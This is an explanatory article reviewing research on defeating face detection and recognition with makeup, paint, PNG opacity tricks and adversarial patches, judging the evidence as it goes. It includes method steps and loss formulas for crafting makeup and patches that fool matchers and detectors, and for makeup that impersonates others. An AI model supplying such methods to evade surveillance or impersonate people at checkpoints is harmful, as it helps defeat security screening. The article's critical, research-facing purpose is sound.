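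The test used 1,200 photographs of 40 celebrities. One picture of each person was edited digitally to add a fixed set of designs, including a hairstyle, eye paint, lip paint and nose shading, so nobody wore real makeup. The 40 edited pictures were submitted to eight recognition systems, five standard research methods and three commercial systems (Google+, PicTriev and Baidu). PicTriev did best against the camouflage, but still failed to name 33 of the 40 people.

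Feng and Prabhakaran do not report how often each system named the same people without camouflage, so some of those failures may have had nothing to do with it. They suggest that Baidu's system, which failed on 36 of the 40, covered Western celebrities less well. If it could not have named some of them without camouflage either, the count of 36 overstates the camouflage's effect. Harvey cites this work as evidence that hiding the oval outline of the head helps block detection. This is plausible for detectors of that period, but the test on the 40 celebrities did not measure that effect.

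### Darkened brows and a trick with image files

Most makeup designs that disrupt detection also attract people's attention. Noever and McKee (2024) looked for a less conspicuous design in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*. They darkened the brow, nose bridge and jawline, where face software places many of its landmarks.

The main test image was a portrait of a bearded man in face paint, generated with Midjourney. The researchers removed the painted lines one at a time and submitted each version to BetaFace, a commercial face analysis service. BetaFace still found no face after they removed the paint on the cheeks. It found one only after they removed the vertical lines at the brow. This suggests that the brow mattered most in this picture, but the beard and tight cropping already hid the man's jawline, so the same lines might be less effective on a clean-shaven face.

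Noever and McKee also wrote a program that finds a face with a Viola-Jones cascade (often called a Haar cascade) and draws 15 random rectangles, circles, triangles and lines over it. The program can repeat this indefinitely with new shapes, and they looked for common features in the patterns that affected detection. In one example, which they acknowledge was far from subtle, large angular shapes over the forehead, mouth and jaw also stopped BetaFace from finding the face. BetaFace found it again once they had made the shapes transparent enough.

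Noever and McKee show a handful of edited pictures and give no miss rates. They don't report how many random patterns they tried or what share worked, which matters because a search through enough patterns will usually turn up a few that defeat a given detector on a given picture. No real person wore the makeup in front of a camera, and they say they have not tested it on video or on MTCNN, RetinaFace or YOLO. They found that BetaFace detected every face in their collection of older disguises, including a CV Dazzle look, and that facial tattoos hid a face only when angular lines covered nearly all of it.

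The same work includes a second method that has nothing to do with makeup on skin. A PNG image file can store an opacity value for each pixel as well as its colour. When a browser shows the picture on a white page, it blends the two:

displayed brightness = opacity × stored brightness + (1 − opacity) × 1

On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel with a stored brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.5 appears on a white page at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Software that ignores the opacity reads 0.2. Noever and McKee chose the opacity of every pixel in a file so that people see an ordinary face while the software reads a different picture. Blending with white can only lighten a pixel, so they first halved the brightness of the hidden picture.

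Microsoft's Bing Visual Search returned similar faces for the ordinary file but no matches for the altered one. Noever and McKee say the makeup also works against Bing, but the Bing result they show comes from the altered file, which has the painted face in its hidden layer. Altering the file might protect a portrait that its owner uploads, but it can't protect someone from a street camera, because the camera makes its own file and the person being filmed can't set the opacity values.

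In January 2025, Claburn reported the work for the technology news site The Register under the headline *Even modest makeup can thwart facial recognition*. A few edited pictures are too little evidence for that headline. Emily Wenger, a computer engineer at Duke University, was more cautious. She told Claburn that people have few sure ways to evade a system, other than wearing a mask, if they don't know where it operates, which model it uses or whether their own face is on its list.

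### Faces covered in paint or tattoos

*Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measured evidence on detection. Ibsen and colleagues collected 500 pairs of pictures from Google image search and YouTube, each showing one person with and without facial decoration. Half of the decorated faces had tattoos and half had paint. They sorted the decorated faces by how much of the face was covered, then ran three detectors on all the pictures: one from the open-source library dlib, the three-network chain MTCNN, and an unnamed commercial product.

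The percentages below are the share of pictures in which each detector reported no face at all.

| Area covered | Pictures | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Less than a third | 156 | 1.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| One to two thirds | 197 | 6.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| More than two-thirds | 147 | 13.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Decoration over less than a third of the face made almost no difference to detection. The highest miss rate in that row was dlib's 1.3%, or two pictures out of 156. When decoration covered more than two-thirds of the face, the miss rates were at least 20 times those for bare faces. MTCNN missed 30 of the 147 most heavily covered faces, and the other two detectors missed 20 each. With so few pictures, MTCNN's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 28%, so the table is weak evidence that it performs worse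 than the others on heavily painted faces.

Many of the missed faces had paint or tattoos near the eyes, or over the eyes, nose and mouth together. This fits Harvey's results with Viola-Jones and those of Wilber and colleagues with Facebook. But the detectors also found some faces decorated in the same places, so covering the eye area does not always prevent detection.

The table may understate the problem, because a detection in the wrong place did not count as a miss. Ibsen and colleagues show pictures in which the region with the highest score was not a face. But the pictures came from many sources, and differences in lighting or sharpness could explain a few of the misses. The main limitation for anyone interested in disguise is that the people pictured had not decorated their faces to defeat a detector.

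Paint also lowered the confidence scores of the faces that the detectors found. On a scale from 0 to 1, the commercial product's average fell from 0.61 for bare faces to 0.31 for the most heavily covered ones, and dlib's fell from 0.45 to 0.23. Detectors might therefore miss a painted face at a distance or in poor light even if they can find it in a clear portrait, though Ibsen and colleagues did not test this. MTCNN missed the most faces, but its average fell only from 1.00 to 0.91, so its scores were a weaker sign that it might miss a face.

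These detectors are now at least five years old. Nobody appears to have published a count in 2025 or 2026 of how many painted faces are missed by RetinaFace, SCRFD, MediaPipe (Google's vision toolkit for phones and web browsers) or current commercial detectors. The closest recent work is *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), by Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues. They painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people with face paint and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint, from two distances and with the head in five positions. This kind of physical test could settle the question, but they report only how accurately ten matchers compared the faces.

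Several participants could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing the paint. This doesn't show that the phones failed to detect their faces, because a phone also stays locked when it detects a face but the match is too weak. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that a strict matching threshold was the cause.

### A phone's face box and a police camera

Four artists, including Georgina Rowlands and Anna Hart, founded the Dazzle Club in August 2019 after news that the King's Cross development in London had quietly tried out live face recognition on the public. Once a month, the club led a silent walk through part of the city, with everyone's face painted in the style of Harvey's CV Dazzle. An Associated Press report published by TRT World describes a walk in Shoreditch with 19 people, at about the time the London police began using live face recognition in regular operations.

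The walkers tested their designs with their phones. A phone's camera app often draws a square around each face it finds, and Rowlands took the absence of a square as a sign that she was hidden. This works well to provoke discussion, and the club's stated aim was to draw attention to surveillance. But it is a weak test of whether the designs would hide a face from a police system, for several reasons.

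A phone and a police system may use different face detectors. Camera apps need to find faces quickly on a small processor, largely to set focus and exposure, while a police system can run a larger network on a more powerful computer. Larger detectors are better at finding difficult faces, so the police system may detect a face that the phone misses.

Even two copies of the same detector can give different results if their owners set different thresholds. Suppose a painted face scores 0.6. An app with a threshold of 0.7 draws no square around it, but a surveillance system with a threshold of 0.5 passes the face to its matcher. The app's user sees only whether the square appears, not how close the score came to the threshold.

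A phone and a street camera also record the face under different conditions. A phone held at arm's length captures it from one angle, in the light of the room where the person applied the paint. A street camera may record her from above in daylight for several seconds as she turns her head, and one good frame is enough to detect her face. Repainting until the phone stops drawing a square around the face does not solve this, because it selects a design that works for that phone in that room.

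If a phone draws a square around a face wearing makeup, the phone has detected the face, but a police system might still miss it, or detect it and fail to match it. CV Dazzle said in 2020 that holding a look up to an iPhone or Android phone does not show whether it blocks detection or recognition. A useful test would need the system's own detector and threshold, a camera in a realistic position, and the same people walking past with and without makeup.

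### The makeup guide for protesters in Delhi

In October 2026 the Indian actor Richa Chadha brought the idea to a much larger audience. Protesters were gathering in Delhi to demand that the Chief Election Commissioner resign over alleged irregularities in the revision of the electoral rolls. On 9 October, the day before a planned protest at Jantar Mantar, Chadha posted a video called "Privacy Makeup 101", as Indulgexpress' *Richa Chadha shares makeup tutorial to evade facial recognition amid anti-CEC protests* (2026) reported. Two days later she posted another tutorial for protesters who were being filmed without their consent. She suggested drawing an extra eye or pair of lips, painting on coloured camouflage and covering the eyebrows with concealer.

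No dedicated fact-checking organisation appears to have examined the guide, but several news outlets questioned it. The Indian Express explained that makeup may change the numbers a matcher computes without stopping the system from detecting the face. It also addressed a 2021 experiment at Ben-Gurion University that seemed to support the guide. The researchers had used machine learning to design makeup against specific recognition models, so their success does not show that any unusual makeup or extra painted features would work. Outlook India wrote that simple makeup tricks are less reliable against modern systems, though it cited no test of its own. The Free Press Journal's *Richa Chadha Shares 'Make-Up Hack' To Dodge Facial Recognition During CJP Protests* noted that the claim was Chadha's suggestion, not a verified technical fact.

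None of these outlets reports testing the makeup on a detector, but earlier tests suggest how it might perform. An extra eye and a second pair of lips leave the real ones visible and would probably cover less than a third of the face. Decoration of that size had almost no effect on detection in the pictures that Ibsen and colleagues collected. Viola-Jones does not use colour, so camouflage painted in red and green of equal brightness would add no contrast for it to measure. Covering the eyebrows removes one contrast, but Noever and McKee's result for the brow came from adding dark lines to a single artificial face.

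Chadha's first post also told people to wear a mask, a cap and sunglasses. The mask is closer to Wenger's advice than the makeup is. Bright paint has another drawback at a protest, because police officers can easily spot the wearer and follow them by eye.

Makeup that hides a protester's face from detection on the day may not protect them for long, because anyone who keeps footage of the protest can run it through a newer detector later. In 2013, SkyBiometry detected faces in Dazzle looks that were about three years old.

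## What does makeup do once the face has been detected?

Makeup can stop a matcher from recognising a face that the detector has found. Everyday cosmetics rarely do this to neural matchers, but makeup designed with the help of a matcher sometimes does. In a 2021 corridor test, natural-looking makeup cut recognition from 48% of the frames with a detected face to about 1%. In a 2026 test of painted stripes and chevrons, ten matchers rejected, on average, about one true match in five with the best pattern. Neither test showed that makeup hid a face from the detector.

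### How makeup moves an embedding

The matcher works only from the pixels of the aligned crop, and makeup changes those pixels. Shading under the cheekbones makes a face look narrower, lipstick changes the apparent size of the mouth, and pencil can change the apparent position of an eyebrow. The resulting embedding points in a somewhat different direction from the same person's stored embedding, so the similarity score falls.

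*Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, 2021) measured this shift using pictures of models and makeup artists from online videos, scored with ArcFace and an unnamed commercial matcher. On the commercial matcher's scale from 0 to 1, two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.96 on average. When one of the two pictures showed everyday makeup, the average was 0.90. When an artist had made herself up to look like somebody else, the score against her bare face was only 0.21. Photographs of two different people averaged 0.05, so makeup meant to imitate someone else moved the score most of the way to a stranger's.

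Reports often describe a failed match as hiding from detection, partly because people commonly say a system has "detected" a wanted man when it recognises him. Researchers also confuse detection with matching. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) calls the outcome of dodging an "undetected result", although the glasses, stickers and makeup it lists were aimed at matchers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that dodging attacks aim only "to avoid detection", but their experiment measured matching.

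A report's numbers are a more reliable sign than its wording of whether a face was detected. If the report gives a similarity score for a face wearing makeup, something had already found and cropped that face.

### Everyday cosmetics

In 2012, Dantcheva, Chen and Ross made the first systematic study of how makeup affects face matching, which they describe in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013). They collected four pictures of each of 99 women from YouTube makeup tutorials, two with makeup and two without. Using four matchers of the time, they compared bare faces with bare faces, made-up faces with made-up faces, and bare faces with made-up ones.

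Errors rose sharply only when one image showed makeup and the other did not. For one of the four matchers, Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch (2019), in *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition*, give an equal error rate of 3.78% without makeup and 15.89% with it. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Eye makeup had the largest effect. The matchers used greyscale images, so the added errors came from changes in brightness and apparent shape rather than from colour itself.

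Recognition therefore depends on how much the new picture differs from the stored one. Rathgeb and colleagues also describe a 2013 study in which identification improved from about 85% to about 95% when people wore a similar style of makeup in both pictures. A traveller who wears her usual makeup both in her passport photograph and at the gate should have little trouble.

Rathgeb and colleagues expected neural matchers to handle makeup better, because they are trained on very large and varied collections of faces, but said this needed testing. Drozdowski and colleagues collected 366 pictures of everyday makeup, and the results support that expectation. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, ArcFace failed to match 0.5% of the faces with makeup and the commercial product failed to match 1.1%. With a much stricter threshold, one false match in 100,000, both failed on about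 7%. These were sharp pictures of people more or less facing the camera, so failures would probably be more common in a dim corridor.

### Makeup designed for one face

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, tried to find makeup that would defeat a matcher without looking odd to a guard. This is the Ben-Gurion University experiment that the Indian Express discussed when it questioned the Delhi makeup guide. The researchers designed the makeup separately for each wearer, in these steps:

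1. They took a frontal photograph of the wearer, other photographs of the same person, and a photograph of a stranger who was not on the watchlist. FaceNet, a matcher whose inner workings they knew, computed an embedding for each.
2. Their software calculated how strongly each part of the frontal photograph affected the quantity L below, and displayed the result as a heat map over the face.
3. They added makeup to the most influential area, such as the nose or cheeks, with a virtual makeup tool called YouCam Makeup.
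4. FaceNet compared the edited photograph with the wearer's others. If it still recognised the wearer, they went back to step 1 with the edited photograph.

The quantity behind the heat map was

L = max(0, distance to stranger − distance to self + 0.8)

where each distance is the squared distance between two embeddings. L gets smaller as the face moves towards the stranger and away from its owner's other photographs. Training a matcher normally pushes the other way, pulling pictures of one person together and driving different people apart.

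To keep the result natural, the researchers allowed only eyeshadow, eyelashes, blush, lipstick, contouring (shading that changes the apparent shape of the face) and reshaped eyebrows, all in everyday colours. They stopped adding makeup as soon as FaceNet failed. A makeup artist then copied the finished picture onto the wearer's face.

The system under test ran ArcFace, which was not used to design the makeup, so the attack had to transfer from another matcher. In the edited photographs, ArcFace recognised none of the 20 participants with the designed makeup and all of them with random makeup, even though the random makeup scored slightly higher on a measure of colourfulness.

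In the physical test, ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28 walked down a corridor past two cameras. Each walked three times, once with no makeup, once with random natural-looking makeup and once with the designed makeup. The cameras took ten frames a second from different angles and in different light, and MTCNN detected the faces. The watchlist held two photographs of each participant and also included everyone in a large public collection of face pictures.

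| Makeup | Women recognised | Men recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 52.53% | 47.57% |
| Random | 31.69% | 35.78% | 33.73% |
| Designed | 0.90% | 1.53% | 1.22% |

Guetta and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing the number of frames in which the system recognised the participant by the number in which it detected a face, so they left out frames with no detected face. If a walk has 100 frames, MTCNN finds the face in 60 of them and ArcFace recognises it in one, the recognition rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, rather than 1%.

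The published percentages therefore measure only the matcher. Guetta and colleagues don't report how many frames they left out, so we can't tell whether makeup made MTCNN miss any faces. Missed faces were probably not a large factor, because MTCNN found all 156 lightly decorated faces that Ibsen and colleagues tested, and most of the makeup in Guetta and colleagues' study was fainter than a tattoo or face paint.

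Even with no makeup, ArcFace recognised the participants in fewer than half of the frames, so the corridor was already a difficult setting. Random makeup lowered that share by 14 percentage points, although ArcFace had recognised every portrait edited to show random makeup. Tests on frontal portraits can evidently understate how much ordinary cosmetics impair a matcher working from video.

The effect of random makeup also varied a lot from person to person. One woman's recognition rate fell from 34.7% to 4.4%, while another's rose from 49.5% to 54.5%. Someone who tries a look once and goes unrecognised can't tell whether she would have been recognised without the makeup.

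### From one frame to an alert

A rate of 1.22% sounds close to invisible, but a camera gets many frames. Over 100 independent frames, which is ten seconds at this frame rate, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.0122)^100 = 0.71, or 71%.

This figure is too high for the people in the corridor, because it treats them all as equally recognisable. ArcFace never recognised 12 of the 20 participants in their designed makeup. It recognised the other eight in between 0.9% and 5.2% of frames. Each walk gave very roughly 100 usable frames, and a system that raised an alert at the first match would have caught eight of the 20 participants, or 40%.

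To limit false alarms, Guetta and colleagues set the corridor system to raise an alert only after seven recognised frames. Judging by the individual percentages, no walk with designed makeup produced more than six, the number one man reached, so nobody wearing it would have set off an alert.

The chance of seven or more matches in 100 independent frames is only about 1 in 4,000 at the average rate, but about 1 in 4 at that man's rate of 5.2%. The participants therefore went unrecognised in large part because of the seven-frame rule. An operator could relax the rule, but this would produce more false alerts. A wearer who stood in view for a minute instead of ten seconds would also be much easier to catch.

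The experiment is still the best evidence that inconspicuous makeup can defeat a matcher on video. But it used only one matcher and one corridor, and each person walked once with each kind of makeup. The wearers also had personal designs and a makeup artist, while a protester following an online tutorial has neither.

*Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller test of full-face makeup. Software generated the design using full information about the matcher, and blurred it along the way to allow for the smudges and misplaced edges of makeup applied by hand. The matcher could identify only eight people, all colleagues from the laboratory, and had to assign every frame to one of them. It never identified the man in makeup correctly, and in 34% of frames it identified him as one particular colleague.

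A watchlist system can also report that a face matches nobody on its list, so a forced choice among eight names is weak evidence of how it would respond. According to the caption, two other figures from this test, 84% and 96%, are the shares of frames in which the matcher correctly identified the man, although the text presents them as the attack's accuracy.

### One pattern for every face

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a design that anyone could copy. They described each pattern of stripes or chevrons by a few numbers for width, angle and colours. Software laid the pattern over photographs of many people at 40% opacity and computed the cosine similarity between pictures of the same person. It then adjusted the numbers in small steps, for up to 500 rounds, to lower the similarity. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture, because very fine stripes are impractical to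 paint.

They optimised patterns on four matchers and checked whether the patterns also worked on others. To predict how real paint would look, they had GPT-5.2 redraw 92 photographs of 32 people with the patterns on their faces. On these pictures, the best pattern, a chevron, cut the average accuracy of ten matchers to 0.262. Accuracy here appears to mean the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepted.

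Real paint reduced accuracy much less. Three painters applied the patterns to 20 people with water-based paint and paint sticks, taking five to ten minutes for each. Average accuracy was 0.995 on bare faces, 0.949 with a random pattern and 0.802 with the best chevron. A striped pattern from a restricted range of colours reduced accuracy nearly as much as the chevron, to 0.828.

| Matcher | Type | Best pattern, predicted | Best pattern, real paint | Random pattern, real paint |
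|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 0.168 | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 0.117 | 0.950 | 0.984 |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 0.442 | 0.944 | 0.984 |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 0.487 | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| TransFace | Transformer | 0.497 | 0.907 | 0.971 |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.310 | 0.801 | 0.957 |
| IResNet50, trained on IDiff-Face (artificial faces) | Convolutional | 0.365 | 0.787 | 0.907 |
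| IResNet50, trained on SFace (artificial faces) | Convolutional | 0.041 | 0.680 | 0.902 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | Convolutional | 0.035 | 0.553 | 0.900 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 0.162 | 0.487 | 0.908 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers, which relate all parts of the picture to one another, resist such patterns significantly better than convolutional networks. The three transformers averaged 0.931 and the seven convolutional matchers 0.747. But the two most accurate matchers under real paint were both convolutional, and the convolutional average is low mainly because of the two FaceNets and the two networks trained on artificial faces. The particular model and its training data may matter more than the type of network.

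The simulation also predicted the performance of individual matchers poorly. It ranked IResNet100 among the three weakest, but IResNet100 came second with real paint. The best chevron was optimised on TransFace, yet TransFace still accepted 91% of true pairs when people wore it.

The real paint had much less effect than the simulation predicted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to how easy the real comparisons were. They took all the pictures of a person on one day, in consistent light and at high quality, and set each matcher's threshold using that day's bare faces. The paint clearly lowered the similarity scores, but many had started so high that they stayed above the threshold. The redrawing used in the simulation does not explain the difference, because the matchers still scored almost perfectly on pictures that GPT-5.2 had redrawn without a pattern.

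This probably also explains much of the gap between the studio result and the one from the corridor, where subtle makeup reduced recognition far more than bold paint did in the studio. In the corridor, ArcFace was already failing on more than half of the frames with bare faces, so a small further drop was enough to lose many of the rest. Each wearer there also had a personal design instead of one pattern meant for everybody. By the same reasoning, the chevrons might work better on a street camera than they did in the studio, though a street camera would also have more frames in which to recognize the face.

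### Making a face match somebody else's

Impersonation is generally harder than dodging, because a dodger can move her embedding in any direction away from that of her stored photograph, while an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person's. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) gives an example with printed face stickers, which reduced one wearer's similarity to their own stored photograph from 0.91 to 0.27. When the same person tried to impersonate someone else, the similarity to that person rose only from 0.16 to 0.46. At a threshold of 0.4 both attempts would work, but at 0.5 only the dodge would.

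In 2021 Yin and colleagues published Adv-Makeup, which computes eye makeup that makes one face resemble another to a face matcher. For their physical trial, they printed the design as an eyeshadow tattoo and stuck it around the wearer's eyes. Guetta and colleagues objected that the patch was conspicuous, and it is closer to a sticker than to makeup applied with a brush. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a later method, ImU, which uses lipstick but needs photographs of both people and a new computation for each wearer.

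Many of the newer methods add makeup to a digital image instead of to skin. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reviews several that use image generators to add misleading makeup, which may protect a portrait if its owner edits it before posting it online. Success still varies from one matcher to another. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which also addresses impersonation, notes that high success rates across different matchers are still hard to achieve.

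Skilled makeup artists have had success at fooling face recognition without computer-generated designs. In a 2013 contest to do this, a female researcher passed as a man by wearing makeup. *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues, 2017) studied such impersonations more systematically, using pictures from YouTube tutorials. In later tests on those pictures, about 8% of the impersonations succeeded when the threshold was set to allow one false match in 1,000.

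Drozdowski and colleagues suspected that the makeup in the earlier collections was not good enough, so they gathered 54 examples from artists who specialise in transforming themselves into other people. The table shows how often the faces in makeup failed to match the artist, and how often they matched the person the artist was imitating. The first figure in each pair is for ArcFace and the second is for the commercial matcher.

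| False matches allowed | Artist not recognised | Accepted as the other person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41% / 71% | 90% / 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% / 77% | 69% / 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88% / 90% | 37% / 54% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% / 98% | 10% / 20% |

An operator can't prevent both impersonation and concealment by adjusting the match threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out most impersonators but lets nearly every makeup artist avoid being recognised as herself. Impersonation is the greater risk at a border gate and concealment at a watchlist camera, so the gate needs a stricter threshold and the camera a looser one.

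The artists' skill seemed to matter more than any natural resemblance. Some succeeded despite a large age difference, or when imitating someone of the other sex. But artists tend to post their best work, and the researchers picked only sharp, mostly frontal images, so the 69% success rate reflects what talented people can achieve in a good picture and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary traveller with a makeup kit would get through a gate with an officer beside it.

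Some pictures also seem to have dropped out before matching. Drozdowski and colleagues list 88 pictures of made-up artists for the concealment test, but ArcFace's error rates correspond to 83 comparisons and the commercial matcher's to 86. The software may have found no face in the missing pictures, or the researchers may have excluded them for a reason they do not give.

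## Can a printed patch hide a face from a neural detector?

A printed patch can hide a face from a neural detector at close range. In the best-measured test, Ma and colleagues stuck two computed black-and-white squares on people's cheeks, and research detectors missed the face in 97.5% of the pictures taken from 60 cm. The patches worked less well as the camera moved away, and nobody appears to have measured them at street-camera distances.

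### How software computes a patch

A patch here is a pattern whose pixels software has adjusted in small steps to mislead a vision model. Training a face detector adjusts the network to reduce the penalty for giving a real face a low score. To compute a patch, the software leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the patch's pixels to make that penalty as large as possible.

In each step, the software calculates how the score would change if each pixel of the patch were slightly lighter or darker, then shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. This calculation runs backwards through the network, so it requires access to the network's inner workings (white-box access). A single-pass detector also scores many overlapping boxes that fit the same face, and the patch has to lower all of these scores, because the detector still reports the face if even one stays above the detection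 threshold.

A pattern computed on a single photograph usually fails in front of a camera, because the face turns, the light changes and the printer alters the shades. Most physical attacks deal with this through expectation over transformation, a method introduced by Athalye and colleagues in 2017. The software looks for the patch δ that minimises

E_t [ L( t(x, δ) ) ]

Here x is a photograph of the wearer, t is a randomly chosen combination of angle, size and light, and t(x, δ) is the picture of the wearer with the patch δ under those conditions. L is the loss, which is higher when the detector is more confident it sees a face, and E_t is the average over all combinations. In practice, the software averages over a limited set of pictures.

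Suppose patch A gives a face score of 0.1 from the front but 0.9 when the head turns left or right, while patch B gives 0.4 in all three positions. A is better on the frontal photograph, but B has the lower average (0.4 against 0.63) and stays below a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A low average doesn't guarantee that every score is below the threshold. A patch with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.37, less than B, but the detector still finds the face in the third position. This matters on video, where detecting the face in one frame may be enough. The average also covers only the conditions the designers included, so a patch computed from pictures taken within a metre may not work at five metres.

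### Black-and-white prints against MTCNN

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, applied this method to MTCNN, a chain of three networks. They knew of no published attack on MTCNN and thought this was probably because it is hard to mislead three networks at once. They therefore attacked only P-Net, the first and smallest network, since the later networks never receive a face that P-Net rejects.

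P-Net is hard to mislead with small details because it processes faces shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. If a face is 15 cm wide, a patch 5 cm wide covers only about 4 of the 12 pixels across, and any fine pattern in it disappears. MTCNN also scans the picture at many sizes. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues looked for the size that contributed most to detecting the wearer's face and computed the patch on that size and two neighbouring ones.

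They photographed the wearer with the head in different positions and in slightly different light, and marked where the patches would go. The software then fitted the pattern to the marked areas, allowing for perspective, and minimised

total loss = face scores at three sizes + α × roughness + β × amount of black

The roughness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns over speckle. The last term, meant for the version on a medical mask, makes the mask look less unusual. The weights α and β had to be set by trial and error.

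In the physical test, the wearer either had two prints on the cheeks or wore a medical mask with prints attached. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues filmed both versions at close, middle and longer distances, and ran MTCNN with commonly used thresholds. They also varied the step between the picture sizes that MTCNN examines, to test whether the patch works at sizes other than those used to compute it. They published the miss rates, each averaged over 1,000 frames, as a chart, and concluded that both the cheek prints and the mask significantly increased misses.

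The experiment showed that a paper print can defeat a neural face detector in front of a real camera. But a thousand frames of one wearer are weak evidence about other people, and Kaziakhmedov and colleagues acknowledge that the patches do not transfer well to faces that were not used to compute them. They also describe no comparison with a random pattern of the same size, so their results do not separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering part of the face.

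### One patch for every face

In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2020) computed a single patch for all the faces in the WIDER FACE training pictures and pasted it onto the faces in the validation pictures. (A different Yang led the work on WIDER FACE.) The patch was half as wide as the face and sat at the top of the face box, over the forehead.

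The attack's main target was a single-pass detector with a very strict threshold of 0.99, so it found only 73.4% of the easy faces even without a patch. The table gives results for the easy set.

| Patch pasted on each face | Faces found (recall) | Reported boxes that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photograph of a lemon | 53.4% | 98.9% |
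| Photograph of another face (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Computed, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Computed to avoid creating a false face | 20.6% | 98.2% |

Covering the forehead with noise lowered the detector's performance by about 18 percentage points, and the computed design lowered it by another 52. The design therefore accounts for most of the drop, but not all of it.

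Yang and colleagues computed patches starting from noise and from pictures of objects such as a parachute, a bottle and a banana. After 100 passes through the training pictures, each patch resembled a face. The detector also classified the patches as faces, often with higher scores than the real faces, so precision fell to 2.7%. The same thing happened with patches of other sizes, in other positions on the face and with three other detector designs.

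Part of the explanation is that the software lowered the scores only of boxes with an IoU above 0.6 with the real face. A patch half as wide as a square face has an IoU of 0.25 with it, so the calculation did nothing to lower the score of the patch's own box. The patch could therefore look like a face, but this doesn't explain why looking like one should help.

A likely reason is that the detector's training treated any box whose IoU with a labelled face was below 0.4 as background, including a large box around a small face. A patch that resembles a small face may therefore make the box around the real face resemble the background examples. The results with ordinary photographs fit this explanation, because pasting on a photograph of a face lowered recall more than pasting on one of a lemon. Resemblance to a face is not enough, though, since the detector still found at least 30% of the real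 faces with these photographs pasted on.

A face-like patch would be a poor disguise for someone who wants the camera to report nothing, because the system would send the patch to the matcher as a face and an operator would see a box on the screen. Yang and colleagues changed the calculation to lower the score of every high-scoring box that overlapped either the real face or the patch. The best of these versions produced almost no false detections, but the detector found 20.6% of real faces, nearly eight times as many as with the face-like patch.

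They also tested whether patches computed on other detectors would work against the main target. Patches from SSD and RetinaNet cut its recall to 29.9% and 28.7%, about half the figure for random noise. A patch from Faster R-CNN, a region-proposal detector, cut it to 3.8%. But their version of Faster R-CNN used the main target as its first stage, so the target was hardly unfamiliar to this attack.

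All of these results come from edited image files. The software resized the patch to fit each face and placed it at the same point every time, and the patch was never printed or photographed. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains on image files collapsed in physical tests. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how well a printed patch might work.

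### Patterns behind the face

A patch that leaves the face uncovered would be more comfortable and would not interfere with conversation. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) filled the whole background of a picture with copies of a computed pattern and left the person untouched. They too used edited image files.

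The result depended heavily on face size. In footage of people walking in a laboratory, where many faces were small, the detector (S3FD) lost 1,033 of 3,000 faces, or 34%. In press-conference videos, where most faces were large, it lost 88 of 3,315, or 2.7%. Two earlier methods, which used one randomly placed patch, hid at most about 1% of the faces in either collection.

Okano and colleagues point out that detectors built to find tiny faces rely on small areas of the picture, so a pattern outside the face has little influence on the score. This helps explain why the successful physical tests put the patch on the face. A wall covered in the pattern would also protect only people standing in front of it.

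### Patches for a detector nobody can inspect

Someone who wants to avoid a real camera seldom knows which detector it runs. Ma and colleagues tried to solve this by computing patches on three public detectors at once (MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes, which differ considerably in size and design) and testing the patches on other detectors.

Their software does not lower the face score directly. It uses a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that contribute most to the score. Inside a neural network, each layer produces many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, that respond to different shapes and textures. The software calculates how much the face score would rise if the values in each map rose, and uses the average as that map's weight:

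heat map = sum of (weight × feature map), with negative values set to zero

On a bare face, the heat map is bright over the face and dark elsewhere. The software combines the maps from the three detectors and adjusts the patches until the combined map is as even as possible, with a second term for smoothness:

loss = unevenness of the heat map + γ × roughness of the patch

Ma and colleagues argue that directly lowering one detector's score exploits peculiarities of that detector, while all detectors depend on roughly the same parts of a face. The argument is plausible but needed testing, because an even heat map does not by itself mean a low score. The method still requires full access to the three public detectors, and only the detector under attack is a black box.

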